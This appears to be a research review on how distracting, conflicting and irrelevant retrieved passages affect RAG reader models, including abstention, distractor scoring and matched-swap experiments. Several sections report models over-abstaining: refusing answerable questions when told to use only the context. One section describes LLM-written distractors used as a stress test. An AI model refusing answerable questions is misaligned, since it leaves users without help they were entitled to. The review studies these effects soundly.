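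PopQA was the worst set for every reader. Even Qwen, which had done well on it closed-book, fell to 3.6% on its easy questions when given a distracting passage. However, Qwen graded its own closed-book answers, which may exaggerate the fall.

### How far does the prompt decide the result?

A model that abstains when given a random passage is following instructions if it was told to answer only from the documents, but is overcautious if it was told merely to answer the question. Yeh and Li's paper prints the prompts for the judge and for the document labels but not the prompt for the readers, so it is unclear which description fits. Other experiments suggest that the prompt's wording matters a great deal.

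Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, asked questions such as who was prime minister of India on 10 February 2012. The answer is Manmohan Singh, but the document states, truthfully, that Atal Bihari Vajpayee held the office in 2002. It is a distracting document with an obvious wrong answer in it. Six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters chose among five options, one of which was "Insufficient information". On questions they had answered correctly closed-book, the results under two prompts were:

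| Instruction | Correct | Chose the document's answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on how to use the document | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Use only applicable context, otherwise abstain | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% |

The instruction turned about half of all replies from correct answers into abstentions. It also halved the number of wrong answers, but removed far more correct ones. The second row looks a lot like Gemma's results with distracting passages, so Yeh and Li may have used a similar instruction, but the resemblance doesn't prove it.

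Irrelevant documents can have an even stronger effect under such an instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs. When told to use its own knowledge, without documents, it answered correctly 83.7% of the time. The test covered only 37 different questions, but such a consistent result leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect.

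Models may not need an explicit rule to abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five high-ranking passages that did not contain the answer. Every prompt told the models to use only the context, and the reply form offered a choice between "answer" and "abstain". Without a further rule, the models answered fewer than 4% of questions in five of the six combinations of model and question set. The exception was Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%. This fell to 1.0% when Setiawan added a rule to abstain if the context was insufficient.

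The rule was much less effective against a false answer. When Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 58.2% of questions without the rule and 41.6% with it. Such a passage still appears to contain enough information to answer the question. When every passage was an oracle document, the rule lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

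Training matters as well as wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B ten passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer. The model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer, and none when it had no documents. Training it to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge raised that refusal rate to 67.8%. After training on prompts with helpful passages, it never refused any question, even when it lacked the answer.

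Some newer models abstain less readily. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests agents on questions whose answer is missing from the collection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of them correctly with no supporting passage, and 39% when the search tool returned a refusal. Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B were more compliant, but only when the wording was firm. They abstained on 92.5% of the questions when the search tool gave a one-line directive, and on 29.2% when it gave a soft warning.

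The abstention rates in Yeh and Li's tables are therefore specific to the models and prompt tested. The difference between the two kinds of passage is more likely to hold for other models and prompts, since it appears in both tuned readers on all four question sets and, less sharply, in the base models.

### Why an oracle document can fail

With a relevant passage, tuned Gemma still answered 27.8% of the hard TriviaQA questions wrongly and abstained on 7.0%. Some of these failures probably come from incomplete evidence, because Yeh and Li also call a passage relevant if it supplies one of several necessary facts. The StrategyQA results fit this explanation. Gemma abstained on a fifth of the hard questions there and answered 56% of the rest correctly, barely better than guessing yes or no at random.

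Yeh and Li point out that some tuned models make more errors on hard questions with a relevant passage than with a distracting one. On TriviaQA, Gemma answered 27.8% of these questions wrongly with a relevant passage and 25.1% with a distracting one. But it attempted 93% of the questions with a relevant passage and only 26% with a distracting one. Of the questions it attempted, it got 30% wrong with the relevant passage and 97% wrong with the distracting one.

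Small models can answer incorrectly even when a retrieved passage contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters on 756 questions, with a passage containing the accepted answer at the top of the results. On questions the models had failed closed-book, exact match was 0% for the smallest model and 14.6% for the largest. Counting wordy and partial answers as correct would raise the largest model's score to about 21%.

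Pandey sorted 2,588 of the failures by type. In 61% to 100% of them, depending on the model, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The 7-billion-parameter model refused to answer in 24% of its failures. Other replies took the wrong name from the passage. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model answered "Liam Neeson", one of the film's actors.

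The passages also led the models to give wrong answers to some questions they had answered correctly without documents. The 7-billion-parameter model still answered only 58.4% of those questions correctly with an oracle passage, and 48.8% with ordinary search results. In a smaller test with ordinary search results, telling the 3-billion-parameter model that it could rely on its own knowledge raised its score only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without documents.

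These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey chose the oracle passages by the answer's wording alone, so some may mention the answer only in passing, which would make a refusal reasonable. Some of the "lost" answers may have failed exact match only because they became longer, with an opening such as "According to the context". Pandey also compressed these models to 4 bits per parameter, which can make them less accurate.

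Wang and colleagues got a very different result when the document was a brief statement of the correct answer. Their models chose the right option for 98.7% of all 959 questions, including those they had failed closed-book. Although their models were mostly larger than Pandey's and the answer was among the options, the result shows that models of this size can use a plainly stated answer. They have more trouble when they must find the answer in a long passage, infer it or combine it with another fact.

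### What the hidden states add

Yeh and Li also measured how passages change the models' internal state. At the last token of the prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the final layer's hidden state. A random passage moved this hidden state far from its value without documents, while a relevant passage moved it only a little. The further it moved, the more often the model abstained. The large shift was mostly absent in the base models.

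This is limited evidence about causes. Just before the first word, a model about to write a refusal must have a different final state from one about to write a name, so the shift may largely reflect the abstention itself.

The earlier layers are more informative. In Llama, prompts with random passages separated from the others by layer 23. Prompts with relevant and distracting passages overlapped until about layer 35 and were still not fully separate at the end. Apparently, the model easily distinguishes off-topic passages, but it needs more processing to distinguish passages that merely resemble evidence and sometimes still mistakes them for evidence. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked their models whether a true statement about the wrong year, place or person applied to the question. The models correctly said no in only 62.4% of cases. Even when they did, they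 chose the statement's answer 20.3% of the time in a separate prompt.

With a relevant passage, Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions, all of which it had got wrong closed-book. This doesn't support Yeh and Li's inference, from the small shift in the hidden state, that relevant passages have limited influence on hard questions. Evidently a small shift can be enough to change the answer.

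### One relevant passage among others

In a second experiment, Yeh and Li put one relevant passage and three distracting or random ones in the prompt, in random order. They also tried all twenty retrieved passages without filtering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on easy and hard TriviaQA questions.

| Reader | Relevant alone | With 3 distracting | With 3 random | All 20 retrieved |
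|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 90.4 / 65.2 | 82.6 / 57.1 | 87.7 / 60.2 | 90.3 / 61.5 |
| Llama4-17B | 89.8 / 62.8 | 84.3 / 48.4 | 90.6 / 55.5 | 94.7 / 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.8 / 64.5 | 85.6 / 55.3 | 93.6 / 66.7 | 92.4 / 68.0 |

The collapse seen with a single useless passage did not recur. Zhou and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-7B, which no longer refused any questions once one of its ten passages held the answer. Yeh and Li conclude that one relevant passage largely preserves accuracy, and that builders can often retrieve more documents without strict filtering.

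That summary is fair for easy questions, where three distracting passages lowered scores by 1 to 9 points across all readers and question sets. They lowered scores by 8 to 24 points on hard questions, for which a reader most needs its documents. Three random passages had no consistent effect on hard questions, with changes ranging from a 14-point loss to a 13-point gain. The test with twenty passages is harder to interpret because the search results may have contained several relevant passages or none. The four-passage prompts were also about four times as long as the one-passage prompts, so some of the loss may be due to length.

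## How much does a distracting document cost when the oracle document is present?

In Yeh and Li's tests, adding three distracting passages to a relevant one lowered readers' scores by up to 24 points on hard questions. An older and much larger experiment, run by Cuconasu and colleagues in 2024, shows how the loss grows with the number of distracting passages. They tested four readers that are now dated: Llama2, MPT and Falcon, with 7 billion parameters each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. They compressed all four to 4 bits per parameter to save memory.

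The experiment used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. Every prompt contained the oracle passage and up to 18 of the highest-ranked passages that lacked the answer. The oracle passage came last (right before the question), in the middle, or first. The table gives Llama2's accuracy in percent, measured by answer inclusion.

| Distracting passages | Oracle nearest the question | Oracle in the middle | Oracle furthest from the question |
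|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | – | 45.9 |
| 2 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 26.4 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 18.0 | 23.5 |

When the oracle passage was nearest the question, the first distracting passage lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, and the next seventeen lowered it by only 5 more. When the oracle passage was in the middle, accuracy kept falling, to 18.0%. That is only 6.8 points above Llama2's closed-book accuracy of 11.2%, so the model had lost most of the benefit of having the oracle passage.

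Cuconasu and colleagues write that a single distracting passage lowered accuracy by as much as 0.24, but the largest such drop in their results is 0.136. That drop is 24% of the accuracy without the passage, 0.564, so they probably reported a relative loss as an absolute one.

The first distracting passage hurt the other readers less. With the oracle passage nearest the question, one distracting passage lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 2 points and Falcon's by 7, while eight lowered them by 10 and 19. Eight lowered MPT's accuracy by only 2 points, but MPT had little room to fall because it answered just 21.5% of questions correctly with the oracle passage alone.

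Llama2 did slightly worse when Cuconasu and colleagues picked the distracting passages with ADORE instead of Contriever, scoring 40.7% with one distracting passage and 36.3% with four. ADORE is a dense retriever trained specifically to tell oracle passages from similar ones that don't contain the answer.

Their example of the effect is less convincing than their numbers. When two distracting passages precede the one about the card game, the reader names Han Solo as the Millennium Falcon's previous owner. Llama2's attention weights, which set how much each part of the prompt contributes to the reply, are high on the first distracting passage. But the reply is also "Han Solo" in their example with the card-game passage alone, so the distracting passages may not have caused the error.

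### The distracting effect score

This experiment treats all high-ranking passages without the answer as one type. Amiraz and colleagues instead score each passage by how strongly it distracts a particular reader. They give the reader a question q and a single passage p that lacks the answer, and tell it to answer from the passage or write "NO-RESPONSE". The correct reply is to abstain. Since the reader must either answer or abstain, the two probabilities add up to 1:

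P(answer | q, p) + P(abstain | q, p) = 1

An answer suggests that the reader has mistaken the passage for evidence. The distracting effect score is the probability of that happening:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

If a reader would abstain with probability 0.95, the passage scores 0.05 for that reader. The score takes little compute because the reader doesn't have to generate any text. Amiraz and colleagues put "NO-RESPONSE" in the prompt where the answer would go, run the model once and record the probability it gives to the first token of that word.

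The score depends on several assumptions. The passage must lack the answer, so Amiraz and colleagues discard any passage that contains the accepted answer or that an entailment model classifies as supporting it. The reader must also follow the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often answers from the passage instead, which pushes its scores towards 1. Finally, the reader must abstain in the expected words, because only one token counts as a refusal. A different wording, such as "The passage does not say", would be scored as an answer.

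The weakest assumption is that the reader takes its answer from the passage. A reader that has memorized the answer, Lando Calrissian, may give it after reading a passage about the ship's changes of ownership, and the passage then gets a high score even though the answer is correct. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that memorization would raise all those passages' scores by a similar amount. This is reasonable for rankings, but they also use fixed cutoffs, which a harmless passage could exceed when the answer is famous.

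### Finding and writing distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues collected passages in two ways. The first was to search Wikipedia with a dense retriever, with or without a reranker, and take the highest-ranked passage that lacked the answer. They also tried an "answer-skewed" search, which subtracts the vector of the correct answer a from the vector of the question:

q′ = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

E_Q and E_D are the retriever's encoders for questions and documents, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. At λ = 0.5, the results were almost the same as in an ordinary search. At λ = 2, many results were off topic and the average score fell to 0.08. The researchers chose λ = 1.

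The second way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four kinds:

- A related-topic passage is about something close to the question. For the date of Abraham Lincoln's birth, it gives the date of his son's.
- A hypothetical passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, it describes a hunting trip in ancient Rome.
- A negation passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, for example as "a common misconception".
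- A modal passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, for example that the pyramids "may have been built" with a certain kind of ramp.

Ordinary search with a reranker gave the most distracting passages overall. Among the written passages, modal ones were the most distracting and related-topic ones the least, probably because related-topic passages offer no rival answer. But for about 48% of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than search with a reranker did. A test that uses only search results will therefore miss some of the passages most likely to mislead a reader.

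### Weak and hard distractors

Most scores were close to 0 or 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% were either below 0.2, which Amiraz and colleagues call weak, or above 0.8, which they call hard. For questions from Natural Questions, they then put the oracle passage and one weak or hard distractor in a prompt, in both orders, and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy, measured by answer inclusion.

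| Reader | Oracle alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

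A hard distractor lowered every reader's accuracy more than a weak one did. With a hard distractor, accuracy fell by about 11 points for the three smallest readers, and even the 70-billion-parameter model lost 6. This supports the score as a measure of distraction, because the score is computed from a prompt without the oracle passage and still predicts errors when that passage is present.

The losses are modest, given that the researchers chose hard passages that lead a reader to give an answer at least 80% of the time when no other passage is in the prompt. When the oracle passage is also present, a hard passage changes the result for roughly one question in ten, so the readers usually still find the right answer.

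Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one hard distractor among the top ten dense-retrieval results for over 60% of questions.

### Do the same passages distract every reader?

Amiraz and colleagues report very high rank correlations between the scores of different readers. They conclude that the distracting effect is mostly a property of the passage and depends little on the model. Some of their own examples are exceptions. The table gives the scores of four passages:

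| Reader | *One Piece* | "On the Road Again" | Airbags | "Roses are red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

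The first question is when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but the passage, a real search result, says that episodes with a new English dub aired there in September 2007. The passage distracted every reader. Llama-3.2-3B still answered 2007 when it was also given the oracle passage.

The second asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude's passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. With both passages in its prompt, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The larger models were much less likely to answer from Claude's passage.

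Model size doesn't fully explain the differences between readers, however. The passage on the origins of "Roses are red" scored 0.98 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but under 0.1 for both the smaller and the larger one. Such exceptions can occur even when scores correlate highly over thousands of passages. Scores from one reader are therefore useful for choosing test passages for another, but any given passage may not distract both.

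### Training a reader on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also used the score to build training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In one version, the passages were ordinary search results. In another, half of the prompts had an oracle passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half had only distracting passages. They report that training on hard distractors raised accuracy by up to 7.5% over training on ordinary results.

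Much of the gain came from prompts without an oracle passage. On those prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.0% of Natural Questions correctly after training on hard distractors and 21.0% after training on ordinary results. The prompt didn't offer the option to abstain, so the model was presumably relying more on its memory.

When the oracle passage was present, the benefit depended on the other passages. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions for prompts that included it:

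| Reader | Other passages | No training | Trained on search results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | search results | 54.9 | 62.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | hard distractors | 44.3 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | search results | 60.1 | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hard distractors | 47.9 | 54.7 | 57.6 |

Training on hard distractors made both models more robust to them, but the models scored about 6 points lower on ordinary search results than they did with the alternative training. The lower scores may be because the models learned to rely less on their passages, since half of the hard training prompts contained no answer. Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often the retriever misses the oracle passage.

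### Contradictions and negations

Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, compared several kinds of misleading document directly. They started with sets of documents that held the answer and changed one document at a time. Their illustration is a question about the tallest building in the world, the Burj Khalifa:

- A conflicting document gives a wrong answer: "Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world."
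- A negated document keeps the right name but denies the fact: the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building.
- An adversarial document makes a similar statement about something else, without contradicting the answer.

The set still included a document with the answer in these three conditions, but not in a fourth, "unanswerable" condition. The table gives the accuracy of a reader with no special training on the three largest of the five question sets.

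| Question set | Questions | Original | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 327 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| WebQuestions | 264 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 46.2 | 0.8 |
| MedQA | 57 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 | 14.0 |

When the oracle document was present, adding a document that stated a wrong answer lowered answer correctness by 4 to 12 points, and adding an adversarial one lowered it by 2 to 11. The MedQA losses are uncertain because 12 points there is only seven questions. Removing the oracle document lowered correctness far more than adding a misleading one.

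The negated documents raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, although they deny the correct answer. Won and colleagues suggest that the reader relies on matching words and its own knowledge instead of following the logic of the text. A negated document repeats the correct name, which makes the reader more likely to write it, and the reply then counts as correct. With the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the reader also picked up a name that the text had rejected, but that name was wrong. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the reader understood the documents better.

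### Have newer readers become more robust?

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. Each prompt held the whole source document, alone or with two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The random documents had been chosen as distracting documents for other questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

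| Reader | Source alone | 2 distracting | 2 random | 4 distracting | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Four distracting documents lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Grok by about 6 points each, a statistically significant drop for both. Gemini's score fell by less than 1 point. These drops are much smaller than Llama2's in 2024, even though each added document was roughly a hundred times as long. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, and Luo and colleagues ran each test only once.

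*IRB* (2026) found that all the models it tested did well when every oracle document was among the top five search results, and it describes the leading models as highly reliable readers.

Other tests show larger losses. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), one distracting passage lowered answer quality by 13.5% on three-step questions and by 14.4% on four-step questions. A second distracting passage lowered it further. Even so, these questions were less affected than the others in the study.

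*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops. In its tests, a language model wrote a distractor for each benchmark question. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4, while a random document lowered it only to 85.0. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0 to 64.3 with the distractors. On another question set, SealQA, Gemini lost less than 2 points, so even a strong model's loss can depend heavily on the set of distractors. These distractors were written to mislead, which makes the MuSiQue result closer to a stress test than to an estimate for ordinary search results.

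### The added document also makes the prompt longer

In most of these experiments, as in Yeh and Li's test with four passages, some of the loss may come from the longer prompt.

Longer input can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model can retrieve the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the information needed for a task and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the needed text word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. The effect varied by model. With up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks.

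We can infer little from such long prompts about the effect of the first passage added in the 2024 experiment, which was only 100 words long. In that experiment, a single distracting passage lowered Llama2's score by 13.6 points. A random passage in the same place, unrelated to the question, lowered it by 7.8 points, more than half as much.

The comparison of weak and hard distractors avoids much of this problem because both prompts contain two passages. Scores with the two types differed by 5 to 8 points, depending on the reader. Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with five passages in every prompt. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by about 6 points when the hard passage was in the middle and 7 when it was last, nearest the question.

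Prompts with the same number of documents can still differ in length. Luo and colleagues chose distracting and random documents with similar page counts, but the typical prompt still had 11% more characters with two distracting documents than with two random ones, and 6% more with four. GPT-5-mini scored 3 to 4 points lower with distracting documents than with random ones, a gap small enough that the extra text could explain part of it.

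## How is one type swapped for another without changing the length, and what does the swap show?

A matched swap separates the harm done by distracting text from the harm done by a longer prompt. Experimenters replace the extra documents in a prompt with the same number of documents of another type, keeping the token count the same, so length can't explain a difference in the scores.

### The procedure

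A careful swap takes seven steps:

1. Choose a question and its oracle document, and keep both unchanged.
2. Fix the number of documents, the number of tokens in each, and the oracle document's place in the order.
3. Take distracting documents from the top of a retriever's ranking for the question, and irrelevant documents from elsewhere in the same collection.
4. Discard every document that gives away the answer, using the same test for both types.
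5. Cut all documents to the same length, counting tokens as the reader does and keeping the answer inside the oracle document.
6. Build two prompts that differ only in the type of the other documents.
7. Give both prompts to the same reader, with the same instructions, and compare its replies question by question.

Suppose the prompt for the Millennium Falcon question can hold 1,000 tokens. The instructions and question take 100, which leaves 900 for five documents, or 180 each. Each document uses 10 tokens for its number and title and 170 for its text. The card-game passage goes third in both versions of the prompt. In one, the other four passages are about the Falcon but name no earlier owner. In the other, they are about unrelated subjects, such as the novelist Richard Yates. If a passage is shorter than 170 tokens, the experimenters can choose a longer one or add the text that follows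 it on its page. Padding it with blank space would make it look different from the others.

Of the two remaining prompts, one contains only the oracle document and the other contains only distracting documents. The scores in the table are invented examples of results over many such questions.

| Condition | Documents | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle alone | the card-game passage | 280 | 80% |
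| Oracle plus irrelevant | the card-game passage and four on other subjects | 1,000 | 76% |
| Oracle plus distracting | the card-game passage and four about the Falcon | 1,000 | 64% |
| Distracting alone | five about the Falcon, none with the answer | 1,000 | 20% |

Two subtractions divide up the loss:

length effect = oracle alone − oracle plus irrelevant = 80 − 76 = 4 points

competition effect = oracle plus irrelevant − oracle plus distracting = 76 − 64 = 12 points

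In this example, the added documents lower the score by 16 points, and competition accounts for three quarters of that drop. Of the two subtractions, only the second is a matched swap. The first relies on the assumption that irrelevant documents only take up room, and it also includes the effect of having to find the right document among five. The step from the third condition to the fourth is another matched swap, in which a distracting document replaces the oracle document and the score falls by 44 points. The four scores together can also help diagnose a retriever's failures.

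### Comparing replies question by question

Some questions are hard for a reader whatever documents it gets, and comparing its two answers to the same question removes much of the variation this causes. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a standard way to do this, which also works for swaps. Each question i gets a difference dᵢ, which is 1 if the reader is right only after the change, −1 if it is right only before, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences, times 100, is the change in accuracy in percentage points.

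A paired bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty. A program samples from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose correctness changed and calculates how often coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly.

For example, suppose a swap raises a reader's score on 200 questions from 30% to 38% by fixing 30 wrong answers and spoiling 14 correct ones. The 95% interval for the 8-point gain runs from about 2 to 14 points. If the swap were equally likely to fix or spoil an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If the experimenters had used 200 different questions for each condition, the interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, and they couldn't rule out that the swap had no effect.

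### Replacing 15 of 19 distracting passages

Repantis and colleagues applied a matched swap to two small readers, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They cut every passage to 50 words, centring the oracle passage on the answer where they could. Each reader received the oracle passage either alone or with 19 distracting passages. The distracting passages were the ones BM25 ranked highest among those that didn't contain the answer's wording. They then replaced 15 of the 19 with passages that BM25 had ranked low, which also didn't contain the answer's wording.

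| Reader and measure | Oracle alone | 19 distracting | 4 distracting, 15 low-ranked | Gain from the swap (95% interval) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) | 21% |
| Phi-2, token F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | 0.057 (0.016 to 0.099) | 23% |
| Qwen, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) | 15% |
| Qwen, token F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 0.068 (0.015 to 0.122) | 23% |

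The last column is the gain divided by the loss. For Phi-2's exact match, the loss is 52.5 − 24.5 = 28.0 points, so the 6.0-point gain is 21% of the loss. Answer inclusion rose by 7.0 points for Phi-2 (interval 1.0 to 13.0) and by 9.0 for Qwen (2.5 to 15.5). Only the interval for Qwen's exact match includes zero. The intervals are wide because the sample was small. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions, so Phi-2's 6-point gain in exact match would be a net gain of 12 answers.

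This is good evidence that competition lowers correctness at equal length. Length may not have caused the other four fifths of the loss, however, because four distracting passages remained in the prompt after the swap. In the 2024 tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, when the oracle passage was nearest the question, four distracting passages lowered Llama2's accuracy almost as much as eighteen did. If Phi-2 and Qwen behave similarly, replacing all 19 passages would have recovered considerably more. The 6 points are therefore probably a low estimate of the competition effect.

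Some of the loss in exact match may also come from wordier replies. With 19 distracting passages, Phi-2 gave the answer within a longer reply for almost half of the questions.

The effect nearly disappeared when the passages were longer. With 80-word passages, the swap left Qwen's exact match unchanged and raised its token F1 by 0.020. There was little to recover, because the 19 distracting passages had lowered exact match only from 31.0 to 29.5. Repantis and colleagues suggest that a longer passage keeps more of the context around the answer, which makes the right passage easier to recognise. But with the oracle passage alone, Qwen scored 20 points lower on 80-word passages than on 50-word ones, which they attribute to the extra text around the answer. Adding 30 words per passage changed the score far more than the swap did, so an estimate of the competition effect is hard to interpret without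 the passage length.

They also gave Qwen up to 79 distracting passages of 80 words and calculated its retention, the score with H distracting passages as a share of the score with none:

R(H) = M(H) / M(0)

At H = 79, exact match was 24.0, so retention R was 24.0 / 31.0, or 77%. Retention for token F1 was 71%. A curve like this is useful for choosing how many documents to retrieve, but each added passage also lengthens the prompt, so the curve can't show how much of the drop comes from competing passages and how much from the longer prompt.

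### Using other questions' distracting documents

Luo and colleagues swapped whole documents and tested stronger readers. For random documents, they used distracting documents from other questions. This was a good control because both types came from the same searches and passed the same quality checks, and differed mainly in whether they were about the question's subject.

The table shows how many points lower or higher each reader scored with distracting documents than with the same number of random ones.

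| Reader | 2 added documents | 4 added documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −3.0 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.7 | −2.5 |

GPT-5-mini's gaps amount to 8 and 11 of the 270 questions and are statistically significant when pooled (p = 0.016). The other two readers each have one cell where the gap reverses, by four questions for Gemini and two for Grok. These reversals are too small to suggest that distracting documents help, but they show that the experiment can't measure an effect this small for one reader at a time. The average of the six cells is a loss of 1.4 points.

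The extra length of the distracting prompts probably explains little of GPT-5-mini's gap. Going from two random documents to four added about 112,000 characters to the typical prompt and lowered the model's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the 28,000 extra characters in the two-document comparison would lower the score by about half a point of the 3.0-point gap, and the 21,000 in the four-document comparison would lower it by less.

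The competition effect may also be small here because the oracle document itself gives the reader plenty of distracting text, even before the experimenters add any. The source documents have a median length of 28 pages, and most of those pages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer.

### What kind of resemblance does the damage?

Distracting documents can resemble the oracle document in subject, in wording or in the names they mention. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, compared these at a fixed length. Each prompt held 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and one record had the answer. One question was "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", after a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the answer is Dragonstone. The other 299 records were of one of four kinds:

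- Unrelated records described objects such as a dragon egg.
- Same-domain records gave other facts from the same fictional world, such as battles.
- Same-format records used the oracle record's exact sentence for a different character: "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y."
- Near-alias records used that sentence for characters with the same surname, such as Renly Baratheon.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly with unrelated or same-domain records. With same-format records, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. With near-alias records, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern, but its provider rejected 96% of the calls, leaving only 72 answers across the four conditions.

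The same-format records therefore did the most harm, but the conditions differ by only a few errors. Claude got 4 of 36 questions wrong with same-format records and none of 32 with near-alias ones. GPT-4.1 got 2 of 60 and 1 of 60 wrong, respectively. Only Claude's 11.1-point fall from the unrelated baseline with same-format records has an interval that excludes zero (2.8 to 22.2). However, 35% of Claude's calls had failed, more often when prompts were longer. Near-alias records share the format as well as the surname, so the safest conclusion is that adding a similar name to a matching format did no further harm that this test could detect. The near-alias prompts also presumably repeated a few names, since one family can't supply 299 different people, and this may have made Stannis easier to pick out.

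Claude cited the wrong record whenever it answered wrongly, while GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even for its three wrong answers. The characters are famous enough that both models could have answered some questions from memory, which would hide part of the effect.

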